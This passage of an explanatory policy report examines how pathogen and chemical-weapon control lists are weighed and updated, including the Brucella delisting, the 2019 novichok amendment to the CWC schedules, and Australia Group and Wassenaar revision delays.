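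CDC acknowledged that the rule might harm the public in two ways: by making the bacteria easier to steal, lose or release, and by making them more attractive as a weapon. It could not measure either risk in advance but expected both to be minimal. For the second, it relied on a 2006 review that described *Brucella*'s place among bioterrorism agents as "mainly of historical significance". The review was 18 years old by the time of the rule, although none of the comments contradicted it.

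The direct savings were small. Of the 236 registered entities, 112 held at least one of the three species, but only three of those held no other select agent, according to CDC. The other 109 stay in the programme but benefit from cheaper shipping and easier experiments. A laboratory that wants to start work on *Brucella* also avoids registration, which CDC estimates takes 12 hours of staff time a week for eight months, at a one-time cost of $29,069.

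APHIS cited the fungus that causes valley fever as a precedent. Both departments delisted it in 2012, and APHIS reported that more research, better public information and greater awareness among doctors followed. The example supports the agency's expectation, but APHIS gave no figures and no comparison with fungi that had never been listed, so it is unclear how much the delisting contributed.

### What a listing costs research

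*Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act* (Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2010) is the best-known attempt to measure the wider burden on research. It examined publications on the anthrax bacterium and Ebola virus before and after the two US laws tightened the select agent rules. The comparison was *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that causes hospital infections and is not a select agent.

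Dias and colleagues found that research on the two select agents had more papers, more authors and more collaboration between organisations after 2002, and did not become concentrated in a few large institutions. But new authors also left the field faster, which did not happen among *Klebsiella* researchers. The most striking change was in output per dollar. The figures below come from *Pathogen Security* (Morse, 2015), a review by a CDC scientist, and the last column is calculated from them by division.

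| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Rise in funding per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (unlisted) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

Dias and colleagues summarised this as a two- to fivefold increase in the cost of select agent research. Funding per paper also rose for *Klebsiella*, the comparison organism. If that rise shows what would have happened without the laws, the additional increase is about 3.7-fold for anthrax and 1.5-fold for Ebola.

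Even those smaller numbers do not isolate the effect of regulation. Government money for both select agents increased after the attacks of 2001, and papers appear years after a grant, so output per dollar would have fallen for a while under any rules. Morse adds that the study did not account for the kind of research involved. Work with monkeys in high-containment laboratories costs far more than work with bacteria in a dish, and universities were also charging more of their scientists' salaries to grants. These objections are sound, although Morse has some stake in the answer, having co-chaired the committee that designed the original US rules.

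The results on foreign collaboration are also hard to attribute to the rules. Joint papers between US and foreign scientists increased for Ebola but, according to Dias and colleagues, declined for the part of anthrax research that did not involve live, virulent bacteria. The select agent rules should affect that part least. In telephone interviews for the same study, most researchers reported more collaboration after 2002, but they said restrictions on transfers and laboratory access made it slower.

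Surveys measure the burden more directly, though less precisely. In 2004 and 2005, over 20% of select agent researchers reported effects on their collaborations, and about 40% had spent research money on security upgrades, according to Morse. A later survey found that 93.4% of investigators still thought the agents should be regulated. Many researchers evidently accept the need for the rules but object to the paperwork and expense, and fear that an accidental breach could end their careers.

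There is little newer evidence. The 2024 estimates from CDC and APHIS cover registration and shipping but not lost research. France has some of the strictest pathogen rules. After they had been in force for more than ten years, the anthrax review *Bacillus anthracis, "la maladie du charbon", Toxins, and Institut Pasteur* called for an evaluation of their effect on research. The evidence indicates that research has lost time and money, probably more for anthrax than for Ebola, but there is no reliable figure for the share of the loss that listing itself caused.

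### Do exemptions open gaps?

The opposing worry is that someone with hostile intentions could escape inspectors' attention by keeping to small amounts or claiming an exemption. A hundred grams of a nerve agent is dangerous, yet a research laboratory that makes less than that in a year does not have to declare it to the OPCW.

An exemption removes a duty to report or register but does not make hostile use lawful. The CWC's general purpose criterion applies to any amount. According to Morse, the 2001 PATRIOT Act made it a crime in the United States, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to possess a biological agent or toxin of a type or quantity that no peaceful purpose reasonably justifies. That offence does not depend on an exclusion amount. Other controls can also cover what one rule exempts. According to the Federal Register rule on mixtures, one of the three Schedule 2A chemicals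 still needs an export licence at concentrations well under 10%, and the other two come under US arms export rules.

This addresses the legal worry better than the practical one. A criminal ban can be enforced only after someone discovers the material, and registration is one way officials discover it. In the 1995 plague case, the supplier's staff became suspicious when the buyer called to complain about a late delivery and described his planned experiments. No law then prohibited him from having the bacteria, and he pleaded guilty to wire fraud. Today he could be prosecuted for the possession itself, but only if someone discovered it.

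Tighter exemptions might not close the gap either. Many select agents occur in nature, and Morse accepts the criticism that someone with some microbiology training could isolate them outside a registered laboratory. The rules are most effective for agents that no longer circulate, such as the smallpox virus.

The registered laboratories' record is somewhat reassuring. Between 2004 and 2010 they filed 727 reports of loss or release and none of theft, and investigators confirmed one loss in 3,412 transfers. The lost organism was a valley fever fungus, which officials later delisted. But laboratories below the thresholds do not file such reports, so these figures do not cover loss or theft of exempt material.

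### Weighing by judgement

None of these regimes calculates the benefit and harm of a listing on a common scale. CWC members recognised the "economic and administrative implications" of their mixture limits but did not quantify them. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Trade Impact of Chemical Weapons Convention Under Review* reports that US officials must certify to Congress each year whether the treaty's limits on Schedule 1 chemicals "significantly" harm legitimate business. The officials invite companies to comment before they decide.

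US agricultural law comes closest to requiring regulators to weigh research directly against safety. Since 2018, the agriculture secretary has had to consider whether listing an agent would seriously impede research on the disease, and whether that harm would "substantially outweigh" the risk of leaving the agent off. The health department's law has no such test. When APHIS (2024) announced the *Brucella* decision, it acknowledged that the rules keep the public safe but "also limit the amount and types of research" on countermeasures. It then gave qualitative reasons for favoring research in this case.

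The agencies published detailed calculations, but mostly about administration. CDC put the government's net saving from the *Brucella* delisting at $8,795.78. That figure leaves out the value of a future vaccine and the cost of a possible attack, the two quantities on which the decision depended. CDC also miscalculated the cost of staff time spent on a laboratory's application. It estimated three hours a week for six months, but the $1,153 it counted covers only 18 hours at the stated wage.

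CDC assessed the benefits of regulation as a whole by citing the 2001 anthrax attacks, which cost billions of dollars, and concluded that stronger safeguards are worth far more than they cost. It did not estimate how much the rules reduce the chance of another attack. The Homeland Security toxin models are more explicit because they link an amount of toxin to a level of harm, but they leave out the value of the research that a lower limit would prevent.

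## How was the chemical weapons list amended after the Salisbury poisoning?

In November 2019, member states changed the CWC's schedules for the first time since the convention took effect in April 1997, adding four entries to Schedule 1. Three of the four cover novichoks, a group of nerve agents that Soviet scientists developed during the Cold War.

On 4 March 2018, a novichok poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal, his daughter Yulia and two police officers in Salisbury, England. In late June, Dawn Sturgess and Charlie Rowley, who lived in nearby Amesbury, found a discarded perfume bottle that contained a novichok. Sturgess sprayed her wrists with it and died nine days later, according to *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020). Britain charged two Russian intelligence officers over the Salisbury attack. Russia denies involvement and denies ever researching or producing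 novichoks.

The CWC already banned the attack under its general purpose criterion. It also obliges members to declare facilities used mainly to develop chemical weapons, whether or not the chemicals are on a schedule. But because no schedule covered the agent, a laboratory that made it for permitted purposes did not have to follow the strict rules for Schedule 1 chemicals.

### The Article XV procedure

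Article XV of the convention sets out how member states change the schedules:

1. A member state submits a proposal to the OPCW's Director-General, who sends the text to all members.
2. The Director-General evaluates the proposal and circulates the evaluation.
3. The Executive Council, a smaller body whose members serve two-year terms, examines the proposal and recommends that members adopt or reject it.
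4. Members have 90 days to object. If none does, the recommendation becomes final.
5. If any member objects, the decision passes to the next Conference of the States Parties, the annual meeting of all members.
6. The Director-General notifies members of an approved change, which takes effect 180 days later.

The change takes effect without governments having to ratify it or file anything with the United Nations. A single objection delays a change but cannot block it, because the Conference treats a contested proposal as a matter of substance, which it can decide by a two-thirds vote if consensus fails. The Australia Group, by contrast, decides only by consensus.

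Only a member state can start the procedure, and in 2018 several governments seem to have overlooked this. *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, a 2022 study by Kelle, a former OPCW policy officer, follows the discussion in the Executive Council. On 4 April, Guatemala asked whether the attack might lead to a change under Article XV. Two weeks later, Italy wanted the OPCW's staff and scientists to propose measures, and Russia recommended that the Director-General draft a change to the schedules. The Director-General could not do so without a formal request from a member state. The first request came on 16 October, 226 days after the attack.

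### Why the scientists could not act in 2011

According to Costanzi and Koblentz, Western governments knew about the Soviet novichok programme by the 1990s but did not try to include the agents in the CWC negotiations. They feared exposing their intelligence sources and did not want to publicise a new class of nerve agent. Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked in the programme, later described the agents in a book. Other writers mentioned them in handbooks, journal articles and patents.

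The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board considered novichoks in 2011, while preparing a review of scientific developments for the members' 2013 review conference. It had no verified information about them. Kelle explains that publications contradicted one another about which chemicals were novichoks, and that many of the candidates had no registry number or experimental data. No independent evidence linked any of them to the Soviet programme. The patents that mentioned novichoks mostly concerned medical treatments and named them only in general lists of nerve agents.

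Little had improved by May 2018, when the Director-General asked the board for advice on new types of nerve agent. Scientists at a laboratory that works with the OPCW had published measurements of one chemical in 2016 and called it a novichok, but no one could confirm that it was one. The Director-General also asked governments to share what they knew. Only Russia publicly acknowledged replying. It sent publications and patents that had featured in political claims that Western states might have invented novichoks. Kelle finds no support for those claims in the documents.

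The governments with the best information therefore had reasons to keep it secret, while the scientists who advised on the schedules depended on what was public or what governments volunteered. The board's caution in 2011 still looks right, because a listing based on the open literature could have covered the wrong substances. One group of chemicals that some publications described as novichoks later failed the OPCW's evaluation for Schedule 1.

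The missing evidence came after the Salisbury attack, when an OPCW team collected its own samples in Britain and several OPCW-designated laboratories confirmed the identity of the chemical that Britain had reported. In its report, the OPCW called it a toxic chemical and avoided the word "novichok", as its official documents generally did.

The board replied to the Director-General in July 2018, three days after the Amesbury poisoning. It recommended that members consider whether to change the schedules. It had also found no commercial source or current use for any of the chemical families it reviewed, which was a reason to list them in Schedule 1.

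### Two rival proposals

The United States, Canada and the Netherlands made the first proposal, which would add two families of novichoks to Schedule 1. Russia followed six weeks later with five groups of chemicals:

- The first two were much narrower versions of the families in the joint proposal.
- The third was a single additional novichok.
- The fourth consisted of two families of carbamates, which are chemically unrelated to novichoks. The United States had researched them as possible weapons during the Cold War but never turned them into weapons.
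- The fifth contained 14 chemicals that some publications had described as novichoks.

Each proposal drew attention to the other side's past weapons research. The joint proposal listed agents from a Soviet programme that Russia denied, and the fourth group in Russia's proposal came from American military research. Both proposals could still be technically sound, and the OPCW evaluated them separately.

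The dates below come mainly from the two decisions the Conference adopted, OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) and *Changes to Schedule 1 of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019).

| Step | Joint proposal | Russian proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Submission | 16 October 2018 | 29 November 2018 |
| Director-General's evaluation | 14 December 2018 | 29 January 2019 |
| Executive Council | 14 January 2019: recommended adoption by consensus | 25 February 2019: voted against adoption |
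| Objection | 9 April 2019, by Russia | 9 April 2019, by Burundi |
| Conference | Adopted 27 November 2019 | Adopted in modified form, 27 November 2019 |

Russia dissociated itself from the Council's consensus in January but did not block it. In February, most of the Russian proposal had wide support. The Director-General's evaluation had found only the fifth group inconsistent with the criteria for Schedule 1. Council members could not agree on that group, and because Russia had submitted all five as a package, the other four failed too. Kelle reports the finding on the fifth group, as do Costanzi and Koblentz, but neither source identifies the criterion it failed.

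Because of the two objections in April, both proposals went to the Conference. Canada's foreign ministry was "very alarmed by this Russian obstruction", according to Sanders-Zakre, who covered the dispute for the Arms Control Association. Russia wanted members to consider the two proposals together. On 30 April it offered to hold talks with the three sponsors on merging the texts, but they refused and insisted on separate decisions.

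Russia dropped the fifth group in September. Costanzi and Koblentz attribute this to the OPCW's negative evaluation and the sponsors' refusal to merge the texts, which left the group with no prospect of support. The sponsors had good reason to welcome the change, since it let them avoid another divisive vote. CBW Events' *The 24th Conference of States Parties* (2019), a series of daily reports from the meeting, notes that the United States and Britain had responded positively in public.

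Without an objection, the joint proposal could have taken effect in about October 2019, after the 90-day and 180-day periods. Russia's objection delayed the listing of the two large novichok families by roughly eight months. The delay also gave members time to keep the acceptable parts of the Russian proposal, so the final amendment covered more kinds of chemical than the joint proposal alone would have.

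### Broad families or named chemicals?

The proposals also differed on how broad a single entry should be. An entry for a family of chemicals sets limits on how its members' molecules may vary, and wide limits can include an enormous number of chemicals.

The joint proposal allowed four parts of the molecule to vary. Kelle estimates the number of combinations by multiplying 880 options for one part, 880 for another and 386,760 pairings for the last two. This gives about 300 billion chemicals, almost all of which exist only on paper. The estimate excludes some variants that the wording also permits, and with those included the number has no theoretical limit. Russia's two matching entries covered seven chemicals, six in one family and one in the other.

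The Russian proposal listed seven chemicals, including the Salisbury agent, which the other proposal also covered. The Russian version had clear advantages for a government that wanted to list only proven threats. Officials could assess each chemical individually, and companies could check their inventories against a short list of names.

Russia criticised the joint proposal for covering chemicals that might not be very toxic, possibly including the proposal's own examples. Nobody could have tested all 300 billion chemicals it covered. Under the Schedule 1 criteria, a close relative of a listed chemical can qualify based on its expected properties, but such expectations become less reliable as a chemical family gets larger.

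The case for listing a broad family is that a weapons programme can slightly alter a listed chemical so that no entry names it. Costanzi and Koblentz warn that narrow entries leave "dangerous loopholes" for such variants. A broad entry covers them before anyone knows which one a programme will choose. This is especially useful when the list changes slowly. The joint proposal took 600 days from submission to entry into force, so members could not expect to add each new variant soon after it appeared.

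The objection about toxicity matters little for these families, because needlessly listing a chemical burdens almost nobody if no one makes it for peaceful purposes. The US Commerce Department checked this in August 2019 by asking companies whether either proposal would affect their legitimate business. A similarly broad entry for chemicals that industry uses in bulk would be much harder to defend, because companies would face declarations and inspections over harmless chemicals.

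Enforcement is a more serious difficulty. A chemist can check whether a molecule fits the description of a family, but Kelle points out that this is impractical for many of the officials who apply the rules, and no one can print a complete list for them. Researchers have proposed software that would do the comparison. Non-chemists would need versions they could use routinely, and governments would have to agree on how to evaluate the software.

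Registry numbers are of limited help in identifying the added chemicals. Neither the joint proposal nor Russia's novichok entries had any when the Conference adopted them. By 23 December, when the OPCW's staff published the combined text, the named examples had numbers, but the other members of the families could still be identified only by their description.

Both sides varied their approach. Russia proposed narrow entries for novichoks but broad families for carbamates. The joint proposal covered two very broad families but left out other novichoks. Academic researchers criticised both proposals for incomplete coverage.

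Some of the chemicals in both proposals were already in Schedule 2, under an older entry for a family of chemicals. Members were still able to move them to Schedule 1 because the convention treats a chemical that fits entries in both schedules as a Schedule 1 chemical.

### Adoption and new duties

After a year of dispute, the chair adopted both proposals in a few seconds, with one fall of the gavel. No delegation had asked to speak, and spontaneous applause followed. CBW Events comments that few people would have predicted this outcome a year earlier.

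The next day, the same Conference could not agree on the OPCW's budget and had to vote, passing it by 106 to 19. Russia and its allies objected to funding the investigators who identify users of chemical weapons, a task that members had given the OPCW in June 2018 over their opposition. Members evidently could agree on which chemicals to list while disputing who had used them, even though the listing arose from an attack that Britain blamed on Russia.

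The OPCW's staff then combined the two decisions into four entries. Entries 13 and 14 are the large novichok families, with some of Russia's chemicals added as examples. Entry 15 is the single extra novichok from the Russian proposal, and entry 16 contains the carbamates. The broad approach therefore prevailed for the two novichok families that both sides had proposed. Entry 15 stayed narrow because no government had proposed a broader version.

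The Director-General notified members of the changes on 10 December 2019, and they entered into force 180 days later, on 7 June 2020, according to the OPCW's *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019). Kelle gives 20 June, which does not fit the 180-day count. The Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling* (2021) gives 5 February 2021 as the date for Canada, although under Article XV changes take effect for all members on the same day.

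The OPCW issued guidance on the new duties before they began (OPCW, 2020). A government with an existing facility that worked with the added chemicals, for example to test protective equipment, had to make an initial declaration within 30 days of entry into force. Inspections were to follow as soon as possible. Declarations of production planned for 2021 were due by 2 October 2020 (McLeish, *Use of novichok agents*). It is unclear how many countries had anything to declare.

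The new requirements did not extend to facilities that no longer existed. In April 2018, a month after Britain accused Russia of the attack, Russia announced that it would demolish the research centre at Shikhany where, according to former Soviet weapons scientists, the novichok work began. Russia's stated reason was that it had finished destroying its declared chemical weapons. Costanzi and Koblentz point out that Russia would not have to declare the site under the new requirements if the demolition was complete by June 2020. Whatever the motive, a public procedure that takes many months gives any government time to close or clear a site before new requirements apply.

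### The Navalny poisoning

On 20 August 2020, 74 days after the new entries took effect, the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill on a flight from Tomsk to Moscow. Doctors in Omsk made a working diagnosis of a metabolic disorder. He was then flown to a Berlin hospital, where doctors diagnosed poisoning. On 2 September the German government announced that tests had found a novichok, and laboratories in France and Sweden confirmed the result.

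Germany asked the OPCW for help two days later. OPCW staff watched the hospital take blood and urine samples, and two designated laboratories analysed them. According to the OPCW's public summary, which McLeish quotes, the poison was structurally similar to chemicals in entries 14 and 15 but was not on any schedule.

Four months before Navalny was poisoned, Costanzi and Koblentz had recommended replacing the single chemical in entry 15 with a whole family, to prevent weapons developers from using close relatives of it. The OPCW's summary did not name the agent used on Navalny, so it does not show whether the wider entry would have covered that agent. But the case was an example of the problem they had described, which strengthens the argument for broad entries.

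The Navalny case is much weaker evidence that a broader list would have protected him. Poisoning someone was already illegal, and the people responsible would have been very unlikely to declare the chemical to the OPCW. Listing the agent would have extended the Schedule 1 rules to laboratories that made it for permitted purposes, but only an honest declaration or a successful inspection would have revealed a secret weapons facility. Kelle instead concludes from the case that no list will ever be complete, however long or sophisticated.

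The OPCW was also unable to investigate in Russia. Russia asked it in October 2020 to consider sending experts, but withdrew the request in December after an exchange of letters about the visit. In October 2021, Britain and 44 other members used the convention's clarification procedure to put formal questions to Russia. Russia responded with a long set of documents that, in Kelle's assessment, did not address the questions.

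### Calls for another amendment

The most detailed proposals since then have come from the researchers Costanzi and Koblentz, who want members to widen entry 15, add another family of novichoks and check the known carbamate nerve agents for other omissions. They presented the case again at a scientific meeting in April 2021, after the Navalny poisoning.

Kelle accepts that adding more chemicals to the list could help inspectors catch up with newly identified agents, but doubts that it would solve the underlying problem. He recommends that members use the 2023 review conference to reaffirm the general purpose criterion and make clear that it applies beyond wars between states, including to assassinations. Members could do both, since a longer list would still omit some agents and reaffirming the criterion would not specify what laboratories must declare.

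The OPCW can also prepare for an unlisted chemical without changing the schedules. Its Central Analytical Database holds reference data that laboratories use to identify chemicals in samples, which can help them recognise an agent after an attack. In July 2025, the Executive Council took a decision on new data for unscheduled chemicals, set out in the OPCW's *Lists of Newly Validated Data on Non-Scheduled Chemicals* (2025). Adding such data is faster than listing a chemical, but it is a much weaker measure because it creates no duty to declare the chemical.

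There is no public sign that any government had submitted the researchers' proposals under Article XV by the Conference of November 2026. Relations among members have not improved. In March 2026, the UK government's *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* accused Russia of continuing to develop and use highly toxic chemicals and cited a finding by five European countries that a different toxin, epibatidine, had poisoned Navalny in prison.

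At the November Conference, Russia failed for the fourth time in a row to win a seat on the Executive Council. It received 46 votes and lost to Poland and Estonia, according to *росія вчетверте поспіль не потрапила до Виконавчої ради ОЗХЗ* (2026), a report by the Ukrainian news agency UNN. Without a seat, Russia cannot vote on the Council's recommendation for a new amendment. It can still submit its own proposal, or send the decision to the full Conference by objecting within the 90 days, as it did in 2019.

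## How do export control and pathogen lists stay current?

Member states have amended the CWC's schedules only once since 1997. The Australia Group revises its export control lists much more often. Evans (2014), in *Revising export control lists*, found that the group's chemical lists had changed almost every year since 2002. US law requires a review of the select agent list at least every two years. Even so, a change can take years to reach the exporters and laboratories it affects.

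### How the Australia Group changes a list

Only a participating government can propose a change. Australia, which permanently chairs the group and provides its secretariat, circulates the proposal to the others. In 2014 Evans put the number of proposals at fewer than a dozen a year, with none in some years. Governments often discuss an idea privately before proposing it. In one of Evans's examples, a government wants to control microreactors, which are very small vessels for chemical reactions. It learns from talks with another government that, besides a technical description, the proposal must consider market capacity, how the chemical industry uses the reactors and where the technology is heading.

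Brockmann (2025), in *The Australia Group at 40*, describes the bodies that then deal with proposals:

- Technical experts discuss new technology. The group used to convene them only when a topic required it, but now has a permanent experts' meeting.
- Licensing and policy officials consider list changes at the Implementation Meeting. They decide by consensus, usually without needing further approval.
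- The plenary, an annual meeting of full delegations that usually takes place in Paris, decides policy, also by consensus.

The group usually meets once more each year, between plenaries. It can also adopt a change without meeting, through the silence procedure (also called silent approval). Participants have a set period to object to a text, and if nobody does, the change is final. Every government can still veto a change, but one with no strong view does not have to respond for it to pass.

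The Australia Group does not wait for its plenary, which met in June in 2026, to change its lists. Its *Control List of Dual-Use Biological Equipment and Related Technology and Software* (2025) is dated 1 October 2025, and its *Control List of Dual-Use Chemical Manufacturing Facilities and Equipment* (2026) is dated 12 March 2026. Its current pathogen list came out on 27 March 2026. The two March lists followed a January meeting in Prague.

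### What changed in the pathogen list

The Australia Group's pathogen list of 21 November 2023 differs very little from the Australia Group's list of 27 March 2026. In those 28 months, participants added no pathogen or toxin and removed one virus. There are three differences of substance:

- Lymphocytic choriomeningitis virus, which rodents carry and which can cause meningitis in people, is no longer on the list.
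- "Botulinum toxins" are now "botulinum neurotoxins", both in the entry and in the exemption for approved medical products.
- A new sentence applies the controls to pathogens and toxins that are "de novo synthesized", meaning built from scratch instead of grown or extracted from a natural source.

The third change matters most for new technology. The 2023 list covered agents that were "natural, enhanced or modified", so an exporter could have argued that an exact synthetic copy was none of these. The new sentence probably makes an existing intention explicit, since the 2023 list already covered chemically synthesised genetic material from listed viruses. A footnote in the 2026 list still has the older wording.

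The group has not published its reasons for any of the three. The chair's statement from the June plenary, Australia Group (2026), attributes recent list updates to "the changing threat landscape" but does not discuss individual items. Under the group's published factors, participants could have removed the virus because it had little potential as a weapon or because export controls on it were impractical. Outsiders cannot tell which reason applied, so they cannot use the decision to predict the next one. Brockmann notes that the group's deliberations are strictly confidential, although it has sometimes explained new entries in public.

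The pathogen list also has a short annex, the warning list, which contains five bacteria and two fungi and did not change over the same period. It includes the tetanus bacterium, which the group acknowledges is found everywhere but considers "worthy of special caution" because past weapons programmes acquired it. A warning list can be a step towards full control. The group's first chemical control list had only five precursors, alongside a longer warning list that governments could use as a guide. According to Evans, participants agreed in 1991 to control everything on that warning list.

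### The wait for national law

An Australia Group decision does not legally bind exporters until their own government enacts it. At a meeting in November 2013, officials recommended merging the group's lists of animal pathogens and of biological agents, and revising the controls on certain valves for chemical plants. Participants later adopted both changes by silent approval. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of the Australia Group (AG) November 2013 Intersessional Decisions* (2015) put them into US law on 16 June 2015, 19 months after the meeting.

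The delay to the merger was harmless because the merger did not change which pathogens needed a licence, but the delayed valve revisions affected the controls on equipment.

The table compares this case with four other US rules, including the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of the Understandings Reached at the June 2013 Australia Group (AG)* (2014) and its *Implementation of Certain Australia Group Decisions* (2024). The last column counts time from the meeting, so the government's own delay was shorter than shown where participants adopted a change later by silent approval.

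| Australia Group meeting | US rule | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|
| December 2012 and June 2013 | 26 March 2014 | 15 and 9 months |
| November 2013 | 16 June 2015 | 19 months |
| February 2020 | 17 June 2020 | 4 months |
| May 2021 | 5 October 2021 | 5 months |
| Four meetings, February 2023 to June 2024 | 23 December 2024 | 6 to 22 months |

The two fastest rules, Bureau of Industry and Security (2020) and Bureau of Industry and Security (2021), each covered decisions from a single meeting. The 2020 rule was fast even though it added 24 precursor chemicals, according to *BIS Adds Australia Group Decisions to Commerce Control List* (2020), a summary on a trade law site. The December 2024 rule combined decisions from four meetings, so the oldest decisions had to wait for the newest. Combining decisions does not fully explain the delays, because the 2015 rule covered one meeting and still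 took 19 months.

Neosaxitoxin, a relative of the shellfish poison saxitoxin, was on the Australia Group's list by 21 November 2023, but the US did not control it until 13 months later. During such a gap, a buyer who needs a licence in one participating country may not need one in another, unless a catch-all control applies.

Other governments have similar delays. The European Union updated its list in September 2026 to match decisions that the Australia Group and two other export control groups had made in 2025, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026). Evans found that governments can apply a change at once if they directly use the lists of the Wassenaar Arrangement, the export control group for arms and dual-use technology. Governments that have to translate the text or fit it into a different national list can take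 almost a year.

### The US select agent review

CDC can change its part of the select agent list without any other government's agreement, but its latest review still took nearly five years. It asked for public comments on 17 March 2020, and its committee of federal experts last met to discuss them that December. CDC published its proposal more than three years later, on 30 January 2024. It finished the remaining steps within a year, closing the comment period on 1 April, publishing the final rule on 17 December, and putting the changes into effect on 16 January 2025.

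CDC's rule does not explain the three-year gap. The COVID-19 pandemic was spreading as the review opened and probably took up much of the agency's attention. A slow cycle also leaves mistakes in place longer. In the proposed rule in the Federal Register, CDC acknowledged that in 2017 it had "inadvertently" failed to propose a higher exclusion limit for conotoxins, and laboratories had to wait until 2025 for the correction.

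To avoid a longer delay, CDC and the Agriculture Department made the list changes first and left new rules on laboratory procedures for later. HHS/USDA's *Changes to the Select Agent and Toxin List* (2024) lists five removals. Besides the three *Brucella* species, the Agriculture Department removed African horse sickness virus and a mildew that attacks crops. The virus is still the first entry on the Australia Group's 2026 list.

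CDC had also asked in 2020 about removing several other agents, including the bacteria that cause Q fever and epidemic typhus. Of the 27 commenters who addressed these agents or the bacteria that make botulinum toxin, 16 supported delisting at least one. CDC kept them all, and for most it explained only that it had considered the comments and the legal criteria.

**Nipah virus.** The 2020 notice suggested moving Nipah virus to Tier 1 because its fatality rate and ability to spread between people resemble those of the Ebola and Marburg viruses, which were already in that tier. Only one comment at that stage supported the idea, and most of the later comments opposed it. CDC made the change anyway, arguing that leaving the virus out would breach the White House order on which Tier 1 is based. According to the final rule in the Federal Register, Tier 1 status also requires a health programme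 for laboratory staff and a site-specific risk assessment.

Outside comments changed CDC's decision on hantaviruses. In 2020, CDC asked whether it should add four of them to the list, citing their fatality rate and the small dose needed to infect someone. Three of the four commenters were opposed. They argued that the infectious dose for people was probably much higher than CDC's figures, because human infections are rare even where infected rodents are common. They also warned that new listings would crowd registered laboratories and slow vaccine research. CDC accepted the point about the dose and dropped the idea. In 2024, all nine comments supported that decision, but only one gave a reason.

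A list of organisms also goes out of date when scientists rename them. CDC changed "Ebola virus" to "Ebolavirus", the name of the whole genus, to match the current classification. It had also planned to list monkeypox virus as "Mpox virus (clade I)", but realised that this narrower name might not cover samples whose clade is unknown, which the existing entry does. CDC also proposed deleting an exemption for a South American virus because the virus's name was obsolete, but didn't give the new name. Commenters asked whether the virus would still be exempt, and CDC restored the exemption under the name "Madariaga virus".

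Laboratories have reported at least 100 discoveries of select agents or toxins that they were not registered to hold, and some of the samples were labelled with obsolete names. CDC now publishes current virus names on the programme's website, so that it doesn't need a new regulation for each name.

CDC has left several questions for its next review, including whether to keep the more severe clade of monkeypox virus on the list and whether to divide the list into more tiers. If the two-year period runs from the last publication, the next version is due in December 2026. It is unclear whether that review has begun.

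### Emergency listing

The US government can act much faster when it lists an agent first and completes the usual process later. On 17 November 2021, CDC used an interim rule to add certain laboratory-made hybrids of the viruses that cause SARS and COVID-19. The controls were in force for more than 15 months before the final rule followed on 3 March 2023. By contrast, CDC finished its review before adding Nipah virus to Tier 1.

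An interim rule is faster, but it gives affected laboratories less chance to correct the agency before they have to comply. If CDC had added the four hantaviruses by interim rule in 2020, laboratories would have had to register before anyone had challenged its figures on infectious dose. A mistake about the hybrids would probably have done less harm, because they are a narrow category and exist only if someone makes them. In 2024 one commenter still objected to their listing, but CDC kept them on the list.

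An emergency rule also depends on officials noticing the danger. During the regular review, one commenter urged CDC to regulate more of the genetic material from which a laboratory could build a select agent. CDC agreed that building agents this way was becoming easier and promised to study the risks, but made no change. The Australia Group's new wording on synthesised agents addresses a related problem, though only for exports.

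### Who gets a say

Anyone can comment on a proposed change to the select agent list. But in export control groups, governments negotiate the changes, so a company or scientist has to persuade a government to take up an idea. Evans found that defence ministries most often want to add items, while requests for removal often come from companies that need a licence for goods their foreign competitors can sell without one. Most proposals rewrite an existing entry, and those can come from almost any source.

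Access varies too. The US Commerce Department holds regular advisory meetings that are open to industry, academics and campaign groups, and industry representatives sometimes join national delegations at the Australia Group's expert meetings. For parts of a list that seldom change, a proposal may begin with a phone call or email to the right official. This favours companies and trade associations that know whom to call. A pathogen entry could affect a small university laboratory just as much, but the laboratory might never hear that a change was under discussion.

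Evans argues that everyone who uses the lists should help revise them, because an entry has to work for customs officers and manufacturers as well as for diplomats. Wider consultation takes time, but it can prevent an unworkable definition. Wassenaar inherited one from its Cold War predecessor, CoCom, which had defined controlled computers by a measure of theoretical performance that no manufacturer used. Companies had to make extra measurements to find out whether they needed a licence.

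The same entry shows how technology can make a list outdated. In the 1990s, a change took around two years to go from proposal to national law, and computers could double in performance in that time. Officials therefore had to guess how powerful an ordinary computer would be when a new limit took effect. Once people could link ordinary machines into a supercomputer, limiting individual machines did little to control access to computing power, and Wassenaar shifted its focus to the software that connected the machines.

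### The Wassenaar blockage

Wassenaar handles about 60 proposals a year by Evans's account, far more than the Australia Group. Governments submit them by early March, and experts negotiate in June and again in the autumn, with informal talks in between. The plenary then adopts whatever has unanimous support. By an unspoken rule, a proposal that fails for three years has to be withdrawn for redrafting.

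Any participant can therefore block a change, even for reasons unrelated to the item. Evans reports that several governments, which he does not name, have vetoed every list change in a given year to make a wider political point.

The risk of such vetoes grew after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Russia belongs to Wassenaar but not to the Australia Group. Brockmann describes the other export control groups as "increasingly bogged down" by the consequences of the war. Wassenaar's experts work from restricted documents, so outsiders cannot tell how many proposals failed or who objected.

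The blockage is only partial. The Wassenaar chair's December 2025 statement refers to recent changes to the control lists (Wassenaar Arrangement, 2025), and the EU's 2026 update put Wassenaar decisions from the previous year into law. The next plenary is due in Vienna in December 2026.

Some governments also add controls without full agreement. According to The Brussels Times, the EU's 2026 update includes "additional commitments" that its member states accepted within Wassenaar, as well as Wassenaar's own decisions. This suggests that the member states agreed to control some items without the support of every participant. The new entries include equipment for making and inspecting advanced computer chips, but the newspaper does not report which entries had full consensus.

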